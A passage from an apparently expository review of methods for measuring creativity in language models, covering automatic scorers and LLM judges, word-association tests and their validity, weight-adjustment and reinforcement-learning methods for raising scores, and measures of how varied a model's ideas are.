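Human raters also disagree with each other, so it is fairer to compare an automatic scorer with one additional rater. In the five German studies with at least three raters, Saretzki and colleagues correlated each rater's marks with the panel's overall judgement. The average correlation was 0.74 for people, 0.80 for OCSAI and 0.66 for CLAUS. OCSAI could therefore replace a single rater on such answers, but not a whole panel.

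Everything above concerns answers written by people, and people also wrote the answers in CLAUS's training data. Patterson and colleagues warn of a substantial risk that CLAUS will score machine-written text inaccurately. Domanti and colleagues found that OCSAI's scores correlated at 0.59 with human ratings of the students' answers, but at only 0.28 once ChatGPT-4o's answers were included. One reason is that the human raters gave nearly all of ChatGPT-4o's answers the same mark, which left little variation to predict. Another is that automatic scorers tend to overrate long and machine-written answers.

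### LLM judges without special training

An LLM can judge ideas from a description of what to look for, without any rated answers. Saretzki and colleagues told GPT-4 that a creative idea should be both novel and effective and asked it for a score from 10 to 50, which they converted to the usual 1 to 5 scale. They chose the wide range to encourage fine distinctions, but GPT-4 mostly returned round numbers such as 20 and 30. They submitted each answer separately because scores shifted with the number of answers in a request. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the human ratings, which was higher than CLAUS's and lower than OCSAI's.

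A more recent model did not do much better. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B graded 139 answers from Stevenson and colleagues' 2022 study. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.64 with the average of two human raters' scores, while the two raters' scores had correlations of 0.67 to 0.84 with each other.

Showing the judge some rated examples helps it match human ratings of originality. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025), two small models' originality ratings correlated with human ones at 0.60 and 0.67 without examples and at 0.74 and 0.76 with them. The examples also made the models' ratings for uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness track their originality ratings more closely, so those three ratings provide less separate information than they appear to.

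The main figures compare as follows.

| Scorer | Correlation with human scores | Unit | Answers tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuseScorer (rarity) | 0.89 | participants | one dataset, grouped by hand | Bangash and colleagues |
| Semantic distance | 0.12 to 0.4 | single answers | earlier studies | Patterson and colleagues |
| Semantic distance | 0.45 to 0.85 | participants | earlier studies | Patterson and colleagues |
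| OCSAI | up to 0.81 | single answers | held back from its own datasets | Open Creativity Scoring |
| OCSAI | 0.66 | single answers | new German data | Saretzki and colleagues |
| CLAUS | 0.65 to 0.77 in ten languages | single answers | held back from its own datasets | Patterson and colleagues |
| CLAUS | 0.46 | single answers | new German data | Saretzki and colleagues |
| GPT-4, untrained | 0.55 | single answers | new German data | Saretzki and colleagues |
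| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 0.57 to 0.64 (ranks) | single answers | 139 published answers | *Breaking Homogeneity* |

Agreement between LLM judges and human reviewers can be much weaker on tasks other than short answers about household objects. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.159 between the two.

### Judges against marketing professionals

Advertising is a practical test because people in the trade judge ideas for a living. For *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) collected 11,012 comparisons from 678 professionals. In each comparison, a professional saw two anonymous answers to the same brief and picked the better one. The answers came from 16 models and covered 100 brands. Some briefs asked for an insight of under ten words, others for a campaign idea or a "wild idea" of under 50 words.

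The team used the choices to estimate a strength *θ* for each model, such that model *i* beats model *j* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ))). The strengths ranged from −0.27 to 0.18, so the best model would beat the worst in only 61% of comparisons.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs under three sets of instructions. They received each pair in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie. Three judges, three sets of instructions and three kinds of brief gave 27 rankings of the models to compare with the professionals'. The rank correlations ranged from 0.04, for Gemini on insights, to 0.63, for Claude on wild ideas. With only 16 models, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance, and 22 of the 27 were below that.

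The mismatch may come partly from the professionals' ranking, which is uncertain because they barely separated the models. Their preferences also differed by country. Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower among British and Australian participants. The professionals picked the answer they preferred, without a marking scheme, so their choices reflect brand fit and taste as well as originality. These correlations are for rankings of whole models, so they are not comparable with the figures for single answers. Even so, Bhat and colleagues' conclusion that an LLM judge is at most a coarse filter seems right, because changing the judge or its instructions often reordered the models.

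Scores on classic tasks did not predict the professionals' preferences either. GPT-4o graded the same models on tasks such as finding uses for a bicycle inner tube. Nearly all got the maximum score for fluency and flexibility, and their ranking on originality correlated at only 0.33 with the professionals' ranking.

### How much one model varies between runs

Even with a perfect scorer, one run would be a poor measure of a model. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* tested 14 models in early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta asked for up to 100 uses for an object at a time, scored their originality with OCSAI and converted the scores into percentiles of a human sample. The models' averages were all between the 66th and 78th percentiles. Each model's best result was about 25 percentile points above its worst, roughly twice the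 gap between the highest and lowest averages, so running each model once could easily rank them in the wrong order.

The instructions also affected the scores. Prompts asking for creative and unconventional uses produced an average score at the 71st percentile, compared with the 63rd for prompts asking for practical and feasible uses. If a study words its request differently for two models, a difference in their scores may therefore come from the wording.

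Despite this variation, only 3 of 1,061 results (0.28%) reached the top 10% of the human sample. The percentiles come from a trained scorer, so some of this could be due to how it scores machine-written text. But Domanti's human raters also gave top marks to ChatGPT-4o far less often than to students. Both results concern models from 2024 and early 2025.

### Test items in the training data

Lists of uses for a brick are easy to find online. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta suggest that the Alternative Uses Test may be overrepresented in training data, or may have influenced how developers tuned their models, which would make scores higher and steadier. They did not test this. None of the five scoring methods would reliably detect copied answers, because an answer copied from a published dataset looks the same to a rater as one the model came up with itself. Rarity scoring might catch a copy, but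 only if the original is in the sample.

The best evidence against simple copying comes from the Torrance test, because its items are confidential. In Freethink's *GPT-4 scores in the top 1% of test-takers for creative thinking*, the researchers who gave GPT-4 the test point out that it could not have found past prompts and answers online. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have repeated stored answers to those exact items, though it may still have benefited from training on many public questions of the same type.

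Qwen3.6-27B may have been trained on Stevenson and colleagues' public ratings, so its agreement with the raters could be overstated. Using new objects and questions could avoid this, but trained scorers have been tested least on such items. *FAQ about Ocsai 1.5* states that nobody had yet evaluated that version on types of task absent from its training. Researchers who write new items would need human ratings for at least a sample of the answers before trusting an automatic score.

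## Word-association tests and what they predict

A program scores the Divergent Association Task from the words in each response, without human ratings, so it is practical to give the test to 100,000 people or to dozens of models.

### How the task works

The psychologist Jay Olson and colleagues introduced the task in 2021. The test-taker's ten nouns have to differ as much as possible in all their meanings and uses, and names and technical terms do not count. A program measures the semantic distance between every pair of nouns:

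score = 100 × (sum of the distances between all pairs) ÷ (number of pairs)

Suppose a list has only three nouns, "cat", "dog" and "justice". If the distances are 0.20 for cat and dog, 0.90 for cat and justice and 0.85 for dog and justice, the average is 0.65 and the score is 65. Replacing "dog" with "glacier" might change the distances to 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, raising the score to 90.

Scorers usually keep only the first seven valid nouns, so a list with one or two misspellings can still be scored. Seven nouns make 21 pairs. If 20 pairs have a distance of 0.90 and the last pair is cat and dog, with a distance of about 0.20, the score is 86.7.

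The human average differs between studies. Hubert and colleagues report 76.95 for 151 people, while *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.86 for 26,585 people from 159 countries or regions.

### People and models on the same test

In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) compared 100,000 English speakers, balanced for age and sex, with models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Each model wrote 500 lists of words. Several models beat the human average, but none reached the average of the top half of people. GPT-4 averaged 85.6 at its highest temperature setting, higher than 72% of the human scores.

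The gap between models and the top half of people is smaller than it sounds. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half lies at about the 79th percentile, so a model can score below it and still beat three people in four. People also reached the top half on the score of a single list, which partly reflects luck, whereas a model's average includes its unlucky lists.

A second large comparison had similar results. Its preprint, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, reports that models were no more creative on average than diverse human samples and that people did better at the top end. The study was later published as *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026) in *Nature Human Behaviour*. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study's 9,297 human participants averaged 78.26, with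 a standard deviation of 6.73. If their scores were normally distributed, GPT-4's 85.6 would be higher than about 86% of them.

Newer models score higher. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 91.7 for GPT-5.4, two standard deviations above the mean of those 9,297 people. The finding that no model matches the top half of people is probably out of date.

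Zhuo and colleagues gave the task to 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters. Within a family of models, ten times as many parameters went with about 1.5 more points, and the gain shrank as models grew. They found the same flattening when the models wrote film synopses, which they also scored by semantic distance. Part of the flattening on the word task may come from a limit on the score, since even a program that optimises it directly reaches only about 94.

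### Random words score higher still

A program can optimise the score without any creative ability. Schapiro and colleagues wrote one that starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then keeps adding the noun that is least similar, on average, to those already chosen. It averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for 55 language models and 78.4 for people. The scores for the program and the models are averaged over three sets of embeddings, so they are directly comparable. The human score uses only GloVe, the standard set for this task, because the original human word lists were not available.

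The program had access to the distances that determine its score, but even randomly chosen words score well. Nakajima and colleagues drew 500 lists of ten random nouns from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. They scored the lists with newer embeddings because GloVe tends to overrate rare words. No model family beat the random lists at any temperature.

Nakajima and colleagues also explicitly told the models to maximise their score on the Divergent Association Task, and most then did better than under the normal instructions. They treat this as a second non-creative baseline, which is less convincing than the first. A model aiming for a high score is doing much the same task under another description, and nothing shows that it does so less creatively.

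The random lists are the stronger criticism, because they show that the score cannot distinguish divergent thinking from noise. The score may still be useful for comparing models that follow the instructions. Someone who picked words from a dictionary at random would also beat most people, but the test could still rank the people who thought up their own words. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that every model scored higher when given the task than when asked for any ten words, so models do respond to the instruction.

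### The conditional version

Nakajima and colleagues proposed a fix called the Conditional Divergent Association Task. The test-taker receives a cue word and names ten nouns that differ from each other as much as possible but still relate to the cue. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list included "harmony", "coalition" and "fragmentation".

The list is scored for novelty and appropriateness. Novelty is scored as in the original task, and appropriateness is the average similarity between the cue and each noun. A model's novelty score counts only if its nouns are, on average, significantly closer to their cues than random nouns are.

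Every model passed this check. Smaller and faster models tended to score higher on novelty, while larger ones gave answers closer to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that scaling, instruction tuning and safety training make models more conservative, but they did not test this. They collected only 99 human answers, too few to compare people with the models.

The check applies to a model's average over all cues, and a model that passes gains nothing from fitting the cues better. A model whose nouns are only slightly more relevant than random ones could therefore rank first. Nakajima and colleagues also rank models on both scores together, which avoids this problem but gives no single winner.

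### Association chains and remote associates

The Parallel Association Chain Evaluation, or PACE, measures how far a model's associations range. The model receives a seed word, such as "rock", and writes three chains of 20 words in which each word relates only to the one before it. A chain might begin with rock, stone, pebble, beach, sand, hourglass and time.

The scorer averages the distance from each word after the first to all the earlier words in the chain, and then averages those results. Suppose the distance is 0.3 between rock and stone, 0.6 between rock and beach, and 0.5 between stone and beach. In the chain rock, stone, beach, the second word scores 0.3 and the third scores 0.55, so the chain scores 0.425. A chain that stays on geology scores low, and one that moves on to clocks and tobacco scores high.

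The remaining test Schapiro and colleagues examined is the Remote Associates Test, a convergent task in which each set of three cue words has one correct answer. They used 30 items.

### Validity and specificity

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what researchers intend it to. Schapiro and colleagues estimated it as the correlation, across models, between the test score and a score on a creative task. If the models that do well on the word test also write the best stories, the test is valid for story writing.

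A high correlation can mislead, because stronger models do better at almost everything. Ratings of creative writing on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, correlated at 0.87 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Any test that correlates with general capability will therefore also correlate with these ratings.

Specificity is how well a test predicts creative results after accounting for general capability. The calculation first predicts each model's writing rating from its MMLU-Pro accuracy. If a model's predicted rating is 1,350 and users rate it at 1,400, its leftover is +50, meaning it writes better than its exam results suggest. Specificity is the correlation between the test scores and these leftovers.

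No test can be perfect on both measures when capability already explains most of a benchmark. Let *v* be the test's validity, *R* the correlation between the benchmark and capability, and *s* the specificity. Then

|*s*| ≤ *v*√(1 − *R*²) + |*R*|√(1 − *v*²)

The bound holds because the three correlations limit each other. If a test correlates strongly with the writing ratings, and those ratings correlate strongly with capability, the test must also correlate with capability to some extent. The correlation between test and capability, *a*, must lie within √((1 − *R*²)(1 − *v*²)) of *vR*. Specificity equals (*v* − *aR*)/√(1 − *R*²), and substituting the smallest possible *a* gives the bound.

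For the Chatbot Arena ratings, *R* is 0.87 and √(1 − 0.87²) is 0.49. A test with perfect validity (*v* = 1) makes the second term zero, so its specificity can be at most 0.49. A test with a validity of 0.9 could reach a specificity of 0.82, and one with a validity of 0.49 could reach 1. The bound therefore matters mainly for tests with nearly perfect validity. None of the existing tests comes close to the bound, so it does not explain their low specificity.

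### What the tests predicted

Schapiro and colleagues ran the tests on 55 instruction-tuned models from ten companies and compared the results with seven benchmarks in four areas.

- Creative writing: the Chatbot Arena ratings, EQ-Bench (an LLM judge compares stories) and Mazur Creative Writing (several LLM judges grade short stories that must include given elements).
- Output diversity: Artificial Hivemind and NoveltyBench, which measure how much a model's repeated answers to one open question differ.
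- Combinatorial creativity: Kombine, in which a model finds analogies between unrelated things and blends them into new concepts.
- Scientific ideation: LiveIdeaBench, in which a model proposes a research idea from one keyword.

In the table, the first number in each cell is validity and the second is specificity. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation (p < 0.05).

| Benchmark | Models | Divergent Association Task | PACE | Remote Associates Test | Conditional version |
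|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena writing | 54 | 0.49* / 0.39* | 0.71* / 0.41* | 0.62* / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| EQ-Bench writing | 35 | 0.76* / 0.53* | 0.71* / 0.30 | 0.44* / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.01 |
| Mazur writing | 21 | 0.61* / 0.68* | 0.76* / 0.52* | 0.51* / 0.28 | 0.29 / 0.39 |
| Artificial Hivemind | 25 | 0.30 / −0.01 | −0.05 / 0.07 | −0.24 / −0.12 | 0.25 / 0.31 |
| NoveltyBench | 27 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.10 / 0.17 | −0.02 / −0.01 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
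| Kombine | 20 | 0.69* / 0.32 | 0.70* / 0.22 | 0.58* / 0.14 | −0.06 / −0.26 |
| LiveIdeaBench | 28 | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.44* / 0.28 | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.05 / −0.04 |

The Divergent Association Task is the best predictor of creative writing and the only test with significant validity and specificity on all three writing benchmarks. PACE has higher validity on two of the three, but its validity drops more after accounting for capability. The Divergent Association Task's result depends on averaging over three sets of embeddings. With GloVe alone, which is the standard scoring, its specificity is significant only on Mazur Creative Writing.

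The Remote Associates Test mostly measures general capability. Its correlations with writing are respectable at first, but they fall to between 0.08 and 0.28 after controlling for MMLU-Pro accuracy, and none of those is significant.

The conditional version does not significantly predict anything, although it looks like the better test of creativity because it requires words to fit a cue. Its appropriateness score alone did correlate with Chatbot Arena ratings (0.50, with a specificity of 0.33). Staying close to the cue therefore predicted users' votes better than producing words that varied widely around it.

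No test predicts output diversity, not even the one that requires words as different as possible. However, the samples are small. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. For scientific ideas, the team could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.56 or more.

Among people, the evidence that these tests predict creative achievement is weaker still. The Divergent Association Task correlates at 0.32 to 0.51 with another test, the Alternative Uses Test. Two meta-analyses cited by Schapiro and colleagues found correlations of about 0.17 and 0.22 between Alternative Uses scores and people's self-reported creative achievements, so the scores account for about 3% to 5% of the variance in self-reported achievement. A 2011 review reported correlations near zero.

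Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also found evidence that the task predicts writing. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on the word task and on haikus, film synopses and very short stories. But they scored the writing by the semantic distance between its words, so the agreement could partly come from scoring both the word task and the writing with similar measures. Schapiro and colleagues' links are more persuasive because users and LLM judges rated the writing.

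### High scores from the same few words

The task fails to predict output diversity because it measures distances between words within one list. A model can write almost the same list every time and still score well.

GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the 55 models, but it used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists at temperature 1. Those lists contained only 98 different words out of a possible 400. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth, used "justice" in all 40 of its lists. Raising the temperature to 2 did not reduce the repetition, and GPT-5.4 then used "quasar" in every list. Older models also repeated words. In the lists that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues collected, "microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's and "ocean" in over 90% of GPT-4-turbo's. The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of their lists.

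The comparison is uneven because repeated sessions with one model are not equivalent to tests of separate people, and one person who took the test 40 times in a row might also repeat favourite words. Repetition still matters for anyone who asks a model for ideas more than once, or whose colleagues ask the same model the same question.

Instruction tuning seems to be one cause of models repeating the same words across lists. Schapiro and colleagues gave the task to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. On average, tuning raised the score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of distinct words across 40 lists from 296 to 97. The largest drops were in Llama 3.2 3B, from 341 distinct words to 13, and Mistral 7B, from 351 to 15. The models were small, with three to nine billion parameters, and one of the five scored lower after tuning.

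A model can both score high and use a varied vocabulary. Cohere's Command R+ ranked 14th of 55 and used 351 distinct words. Schapiro and colleagues call the ability to produce one unusual answer "point creativity" and the ability to produce different answers each time "distributional creativity". They use the term "jagged creativity" for models with only the first.

### Whether creativity is one ability

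If creativity were one ability, a model that excelled at one creative task would tend to excel at others. Hou and colleagues tested 17 models on eight tasks in CreativityPrism. Three tasks test divergent thinking (the Alternative Uses Test, the Divergent Association Task and questions in the style of the Torrance tests), three involve creative writing, and two require models to solve mathematics problems in a new way or write code without some of the usual techniques.

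One study sorted 17 measures into three groups: quality (whether an answer does its job), novelty (how far it departs from existing answers) and diversity (how widely a model's answers range). The largest models led smaller open ones by about 15% on the writing and reasoning tasks but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking. Doing well in one domain or group of measures rarely meant doing well in another, and novelty often correlated weakly or negatively with the rest.

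This is evidence against a single ability, but part of the scatter comes from differences between the measures. In the mathematics task, a novel solution is one unlike the reference solutions, while in one writing task, novel writing shares few phrases with text on the web. Measures this different could disagree even if models had one creative ability. Hou and colleagues classify the Divergent Association Task as a measure of diversity, but Schapiro and colleagues found that it does not track how much a model varies its answers.

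Both studies support applying a creativity score only to the kind of task that produced it. A single word-association test is not enough evidence to call a model "more creative" in general.

### Steering a model toward a higher score

A score that predicts writing in ordinary models may stop predicting it once developers try to raise the score. CreativityNeuro is a three-step method for raising the score without training. It adjusts some of a model's weights, the parameters that multiply the signals passing through it.

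1. Run the model on creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and on uncreative ones, such as "Be precise". Score each weight's importance for each set, as its size times the strength of the signals it receives.
2. Keep the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the uncreative ones.
3. Multiply those weights by a factor slightly above 1.

Schapiro, Park and colleagues tried this on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It raised their scores on the Divergent Association Task by up to 14 percentile points on the human scale, and the average score reached the 94th percentile. For each model they reported the setting that worked best on the task, which overstates the gain.

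To check whether the gain carried over to other tasks, the researchers had the same models answer the Alternative Uses Test and design challenges for a game show. 720 people rated the results without knowing which came from the adjusted models. Average originality rose by 0.36 standard deviations on the first task and 0.40 on the second, which are small to medium effects. Usefulness fell on the Alternative Uses Test. For example, one adjusted model suggested hollowing out a book and fitting it with wooden strips to make a marimba, which raters found original but not very useful.

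Activation steering, a rival method, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a fixed pattern to its internal signals as it writes. The team derived the pattern by contrasting each model's best and worst lists on the Divergent Association Task. Steering also reached the 94th percentile on that task, but it did not reliably improve people's ratings on the other two. Two models with the same score on the word test can therefore differ in how original people find their ideas.

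CreativityNeuro also reduced repetition. The unadjusted models' ten most-used words made up 25.5% of their words in the task, and the adjustment cut that share by 10.2 percentage points. But accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam similar to MMLU-Pro, fell by 3.13 points on average. When the team tried to avoid changing the weights that matter for MMLU, accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points. They conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning depend on the same weights, at least as this method identifies them.

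### Training on an association game

Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained language models on a simplified version of the board game Codenames. One player sees which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue that links several of them. For example, "platform" could link "chair", "altar" and "stage". A partner who sees only the board and the clue guesses the targets.

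A program can compute the game's reward, so the game suits reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward is the share of target words guessed, minus the share of non-target words guessed, minus the share of guesses that are not on the board. If the partner guesses three of four targets and one of three non-targets, the reward is 3/4 − 1/3, or about 0.42.

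The team trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on other tasks before and after. The largest improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, but mostly by small amounts. Its average distance on the Divergent Association Task, calculated with a slightly different formula, rose from 0.584 to 0.589, and the share of distinct words across 100 lists from 25.9% to 28.3%.

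That share fell in the two smaller models, from 20% to 10% and from 16% to 11%, but they became better at reasoning. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the smallest model's score rose from 43% to 57%, while the largest model's fell from 80% to 67%, a difference of four problems.

The largest model also got worse at Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which a player sorts 16 words into four themed groups, although it is one of the tasks most like Codenames. The model completely solved 47% of puzzles after training, down from 51%. It also reasoned at greater length and more often broke the rule that each word belongs to only one group. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the trained and untrained versions solved the same share.

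Deshpande and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a game without word association. The gains could therefore come from reinforcement learning in general or from practice in step-by-step reasoning, rather than from learning to make associations.

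## Measuring the breadth of a set of ideas

Breadth is how much a set of answers varies. Scoring each answer separately can't measure it, because ten highly original answers may all be versions of one idea. GPT-5.4, for example, scored high on a word-association test while giving almost the same list every time.

The set can be one reply that contains ten ideas, ten separate replies from one model, or replies from ten different models. Readers usually notice repetition within a single list, but repetition across separate replies is harder to notice. For example, if people in ten towns each ask a chatbot about their own bridge, they never see one another's answers.

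Suppose a council officer asks two models, in ten fresh sessions each, for the biggest risk of closing the town's only bridge for repairs and running a ferry instead. Model A answers eight times that the ferry will stop running, once that nesting birds will delay the repairs and once that shops on the far bank will lose customers. Model B names the ferry four times, the birds three times and the shops three times. Model B's answers have more breadth, so a useful measure should score them higher.

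### Average distance between answers

The simplest measure is the average semantic distance over all pairs of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs. Suppose two answers about the same risk are 0.1 apart and two answers about different risks are 0.3 apart. Model A's answers form 28 pairs about the same risk and 17 about different risks, so the average is (28 × 0.1 + 17 × 0.3)/45, or 0.18. Model B's answers form 12 pairs about the same risk and 33 about different risks, so the average is 0.25.

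A cosine distance of 0.3 is realistic for two unrelated risks, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, studied answers from 43 models to up to 50 open-ended prompts. When two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, their median cosine similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, a distance of about 0.3. Answers to different prompts had a similarity of about 0.11. An average similarity of 0.8 is therefore only a little above what different ideas produce, and does not by itself show that answers are near-duplicates.

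Embeddings also match people's judgments of meaning only roughly. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate the similarity of the two model answers in each of 90 pairs. Embedding similarity for whole answers correlated at 0.417 with the ratings of similarity in meaning, while a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.606. In one pair, the embeddings gave a similarity of 0.852, but people rated the answers 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

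### Counting groups of equivalent answers

Another approach is to group answers that express the same idea and count the groups. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,100 prompts, such as requests for a riddle or a story. It treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one.

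The team labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small language model on them. To score another model, they draw ten answers to each prompt. The trained model takes the answers in order and compares each one with a random member of every existing group. It puts the answer in the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The trained model agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs, so the group count for any one prompt is rough.

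Models A and B both produce three groups, so this count does not distinguish them. NoveltyBench's second score partly does. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability 0.8, so the answers have weights of 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. The score is the weighted average of the answers' quality, with repeats counted as zero. If each of model A's answers has a quality of 8 out of 10 and its three ideas first appear in sessions 1, 5 and 10, it scores about 2.8. Ten different answers of the same quality would score 8.

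### Weighting groups by size

Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

and e^*H* is the effective number of ideas. A model that spreads its answers evenly over three ideas has an effective number of exactly 3. For model A, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so *H* is 0.64 and the effective number is 1.9. For model B, the shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so *H* is 1.09 and the effective number is 3.0.

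| Measure | Model A (8, 1, 1) | Model B (4, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Number of groups | 3 | 3 |
| Share of the largest group | 80% | 40% |
| Effective number of ideas | 1.9 | 3.0 |

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Sen, Chun and colleagues, 2026) applied entropy to problems that take several steps, such as using household objects to get out of a difficulty. At each step, the model proposes ten possible next steps. A program puts two proposals in the same group if each implies the other. A group's probability is the sum of the probabilities the model assigned to its members, and the score for the step is the entropy of the group probabilities. The model's most likely proposal is then added to the solution, and the process repeats until the solution is complete. The final score is the average of the step scores.

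To check the entropy score, three people compared the proposals of three models on 50 problems and chose the model with the wider range of ideas. The score agreed with the majority choice at a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.49 for average cosine similarity and 0.34 to 0.37 for counts of shared or distinct words. Entropy is therefore the best of these measures, though its lead over cosine similarity is small for a sample of 50 problems.

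Researchers first used this kind of entropy to detect hallucinations. If a question has one right answer and a model's ten replies express several different meanings, the model is probably guessing. If the question is open, the same variety may be a strength, so an evaluator has to decide which kind of question it is before interpreting the score.

### What counts as the same idea

The group counts and the effective number both depend on how finely the evaluator divides the answers. Suppose the engine fails in three of model A's eight ferry answers, the crew falls ill in three and fog stops the service in two. Grouped by cause, model A's ten answers form five groups, and its effective number rises from 1.9 to 4.5. If the engine fails in all four of model B's ferry answers, model B stays at 3.0 and model A now looks broader.

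NoveltyBench's rule helps here because it takes into account what the user needs. A second boat protects the town against engine failure but not against fog or a sick crew, so the officer benefits from seeing all three causes, while a resident who only wants to know whether to expect trouble does not.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies. Counting every comparison in every reply gave an effective number of 6.2. But 132 replies offered several metaphors, and counting only the 617 that gave a single metaphor lowered the effective number to 1.9. A report of breadth therefore needs to state how the evaluator counted.

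### Coverage of what people say

The measures so far compare a model's answers with one another, whereas coverage compares them with a set of human answers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) illustrates coverage with uses for a rope. Suppose four people answer "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt", while a model answers "lasso cattle", "create a swing" and "use it as a lash". The model's answers match three of the four human answers, so coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three answers are close to a human answer, so the "in-boundary rate" is 2/3.

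A program embeds all the answers and matches any two that lie within a certain radius of each other. The radius is the median distance from each human answer to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. As a check, annotators and LLM judges rated pairs of uses for a rope. They called 77% of the matched pairs clearly similar, compared with 23% of the unmatched pairs.

Yang and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For the rope, the models covered 21% of the human answers on average at temperature 0.3 and 50% at temperature 1. A second group of people of the same size covered 89%. The models' in-boundary rate fell only from 97% to 92% as temperature rose, and stayed above the second group's 90%.

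Both people and models reached human answers more easily when those answers lay near many others, but models fell further behind people on the outlying ones. In a test with Harry Potter fan fiction, the human passages that a model reached had more of the books' own characters, places and dialogue, while the passages it missed more often included outside characters. Each model added to a pool of answers increased coverage by less than the one before, and the pool still covered less than the second group of people.

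These figures depend a lot on the radius. On the rope task, the models' coverage was 21% of the human level with a smaller radius and 60% with a larger one. The prompt also asked for "feasible" uses in one to five words, and similar wording has lowered originality scores in other studies. Ideas that nobody in the human sample had don't count towards coverage, so a brilliant new use for a rope scores the same as nonsense.

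### Sameness within and between models

The best-known evidence of narrow output is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The team collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that real users had asked a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave the same line, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

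Schaeffer and colleagues object that these similarities have no suitable baseline. The only reference point Jiang and colleagues gave was the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, 0.1 to 0.2. Different ideas in answer to the same question reach about 0.7, so much of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same question. This does not explain all of it, however. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs from the same model had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas.

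The most important missing baseline is a human one. "Time is a river" is one of the oldest metaphors, so a group of people might also repeat it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, later published in *PNAS Nexus*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three tests of divergent thinking to seven models from different companies, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and to 102 people as a baseline. On the Alternative Uses Test, individual answers were about equally original, scoring 0.711 for the models and 0.696 for people. But the models' lists of uses were more alike, with an average distance between two test-takers' lists of 0.459 for the models and 0.738 for people. The models also varied less on the other two tests.

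Part of the gap between models and people came from the form of their answers. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, half the original difference. Human data from before chatbots were common gave similar results. Five Llama models were about as similar to one another as the seven unrelated models were, so switching to another company's model adds little variety.

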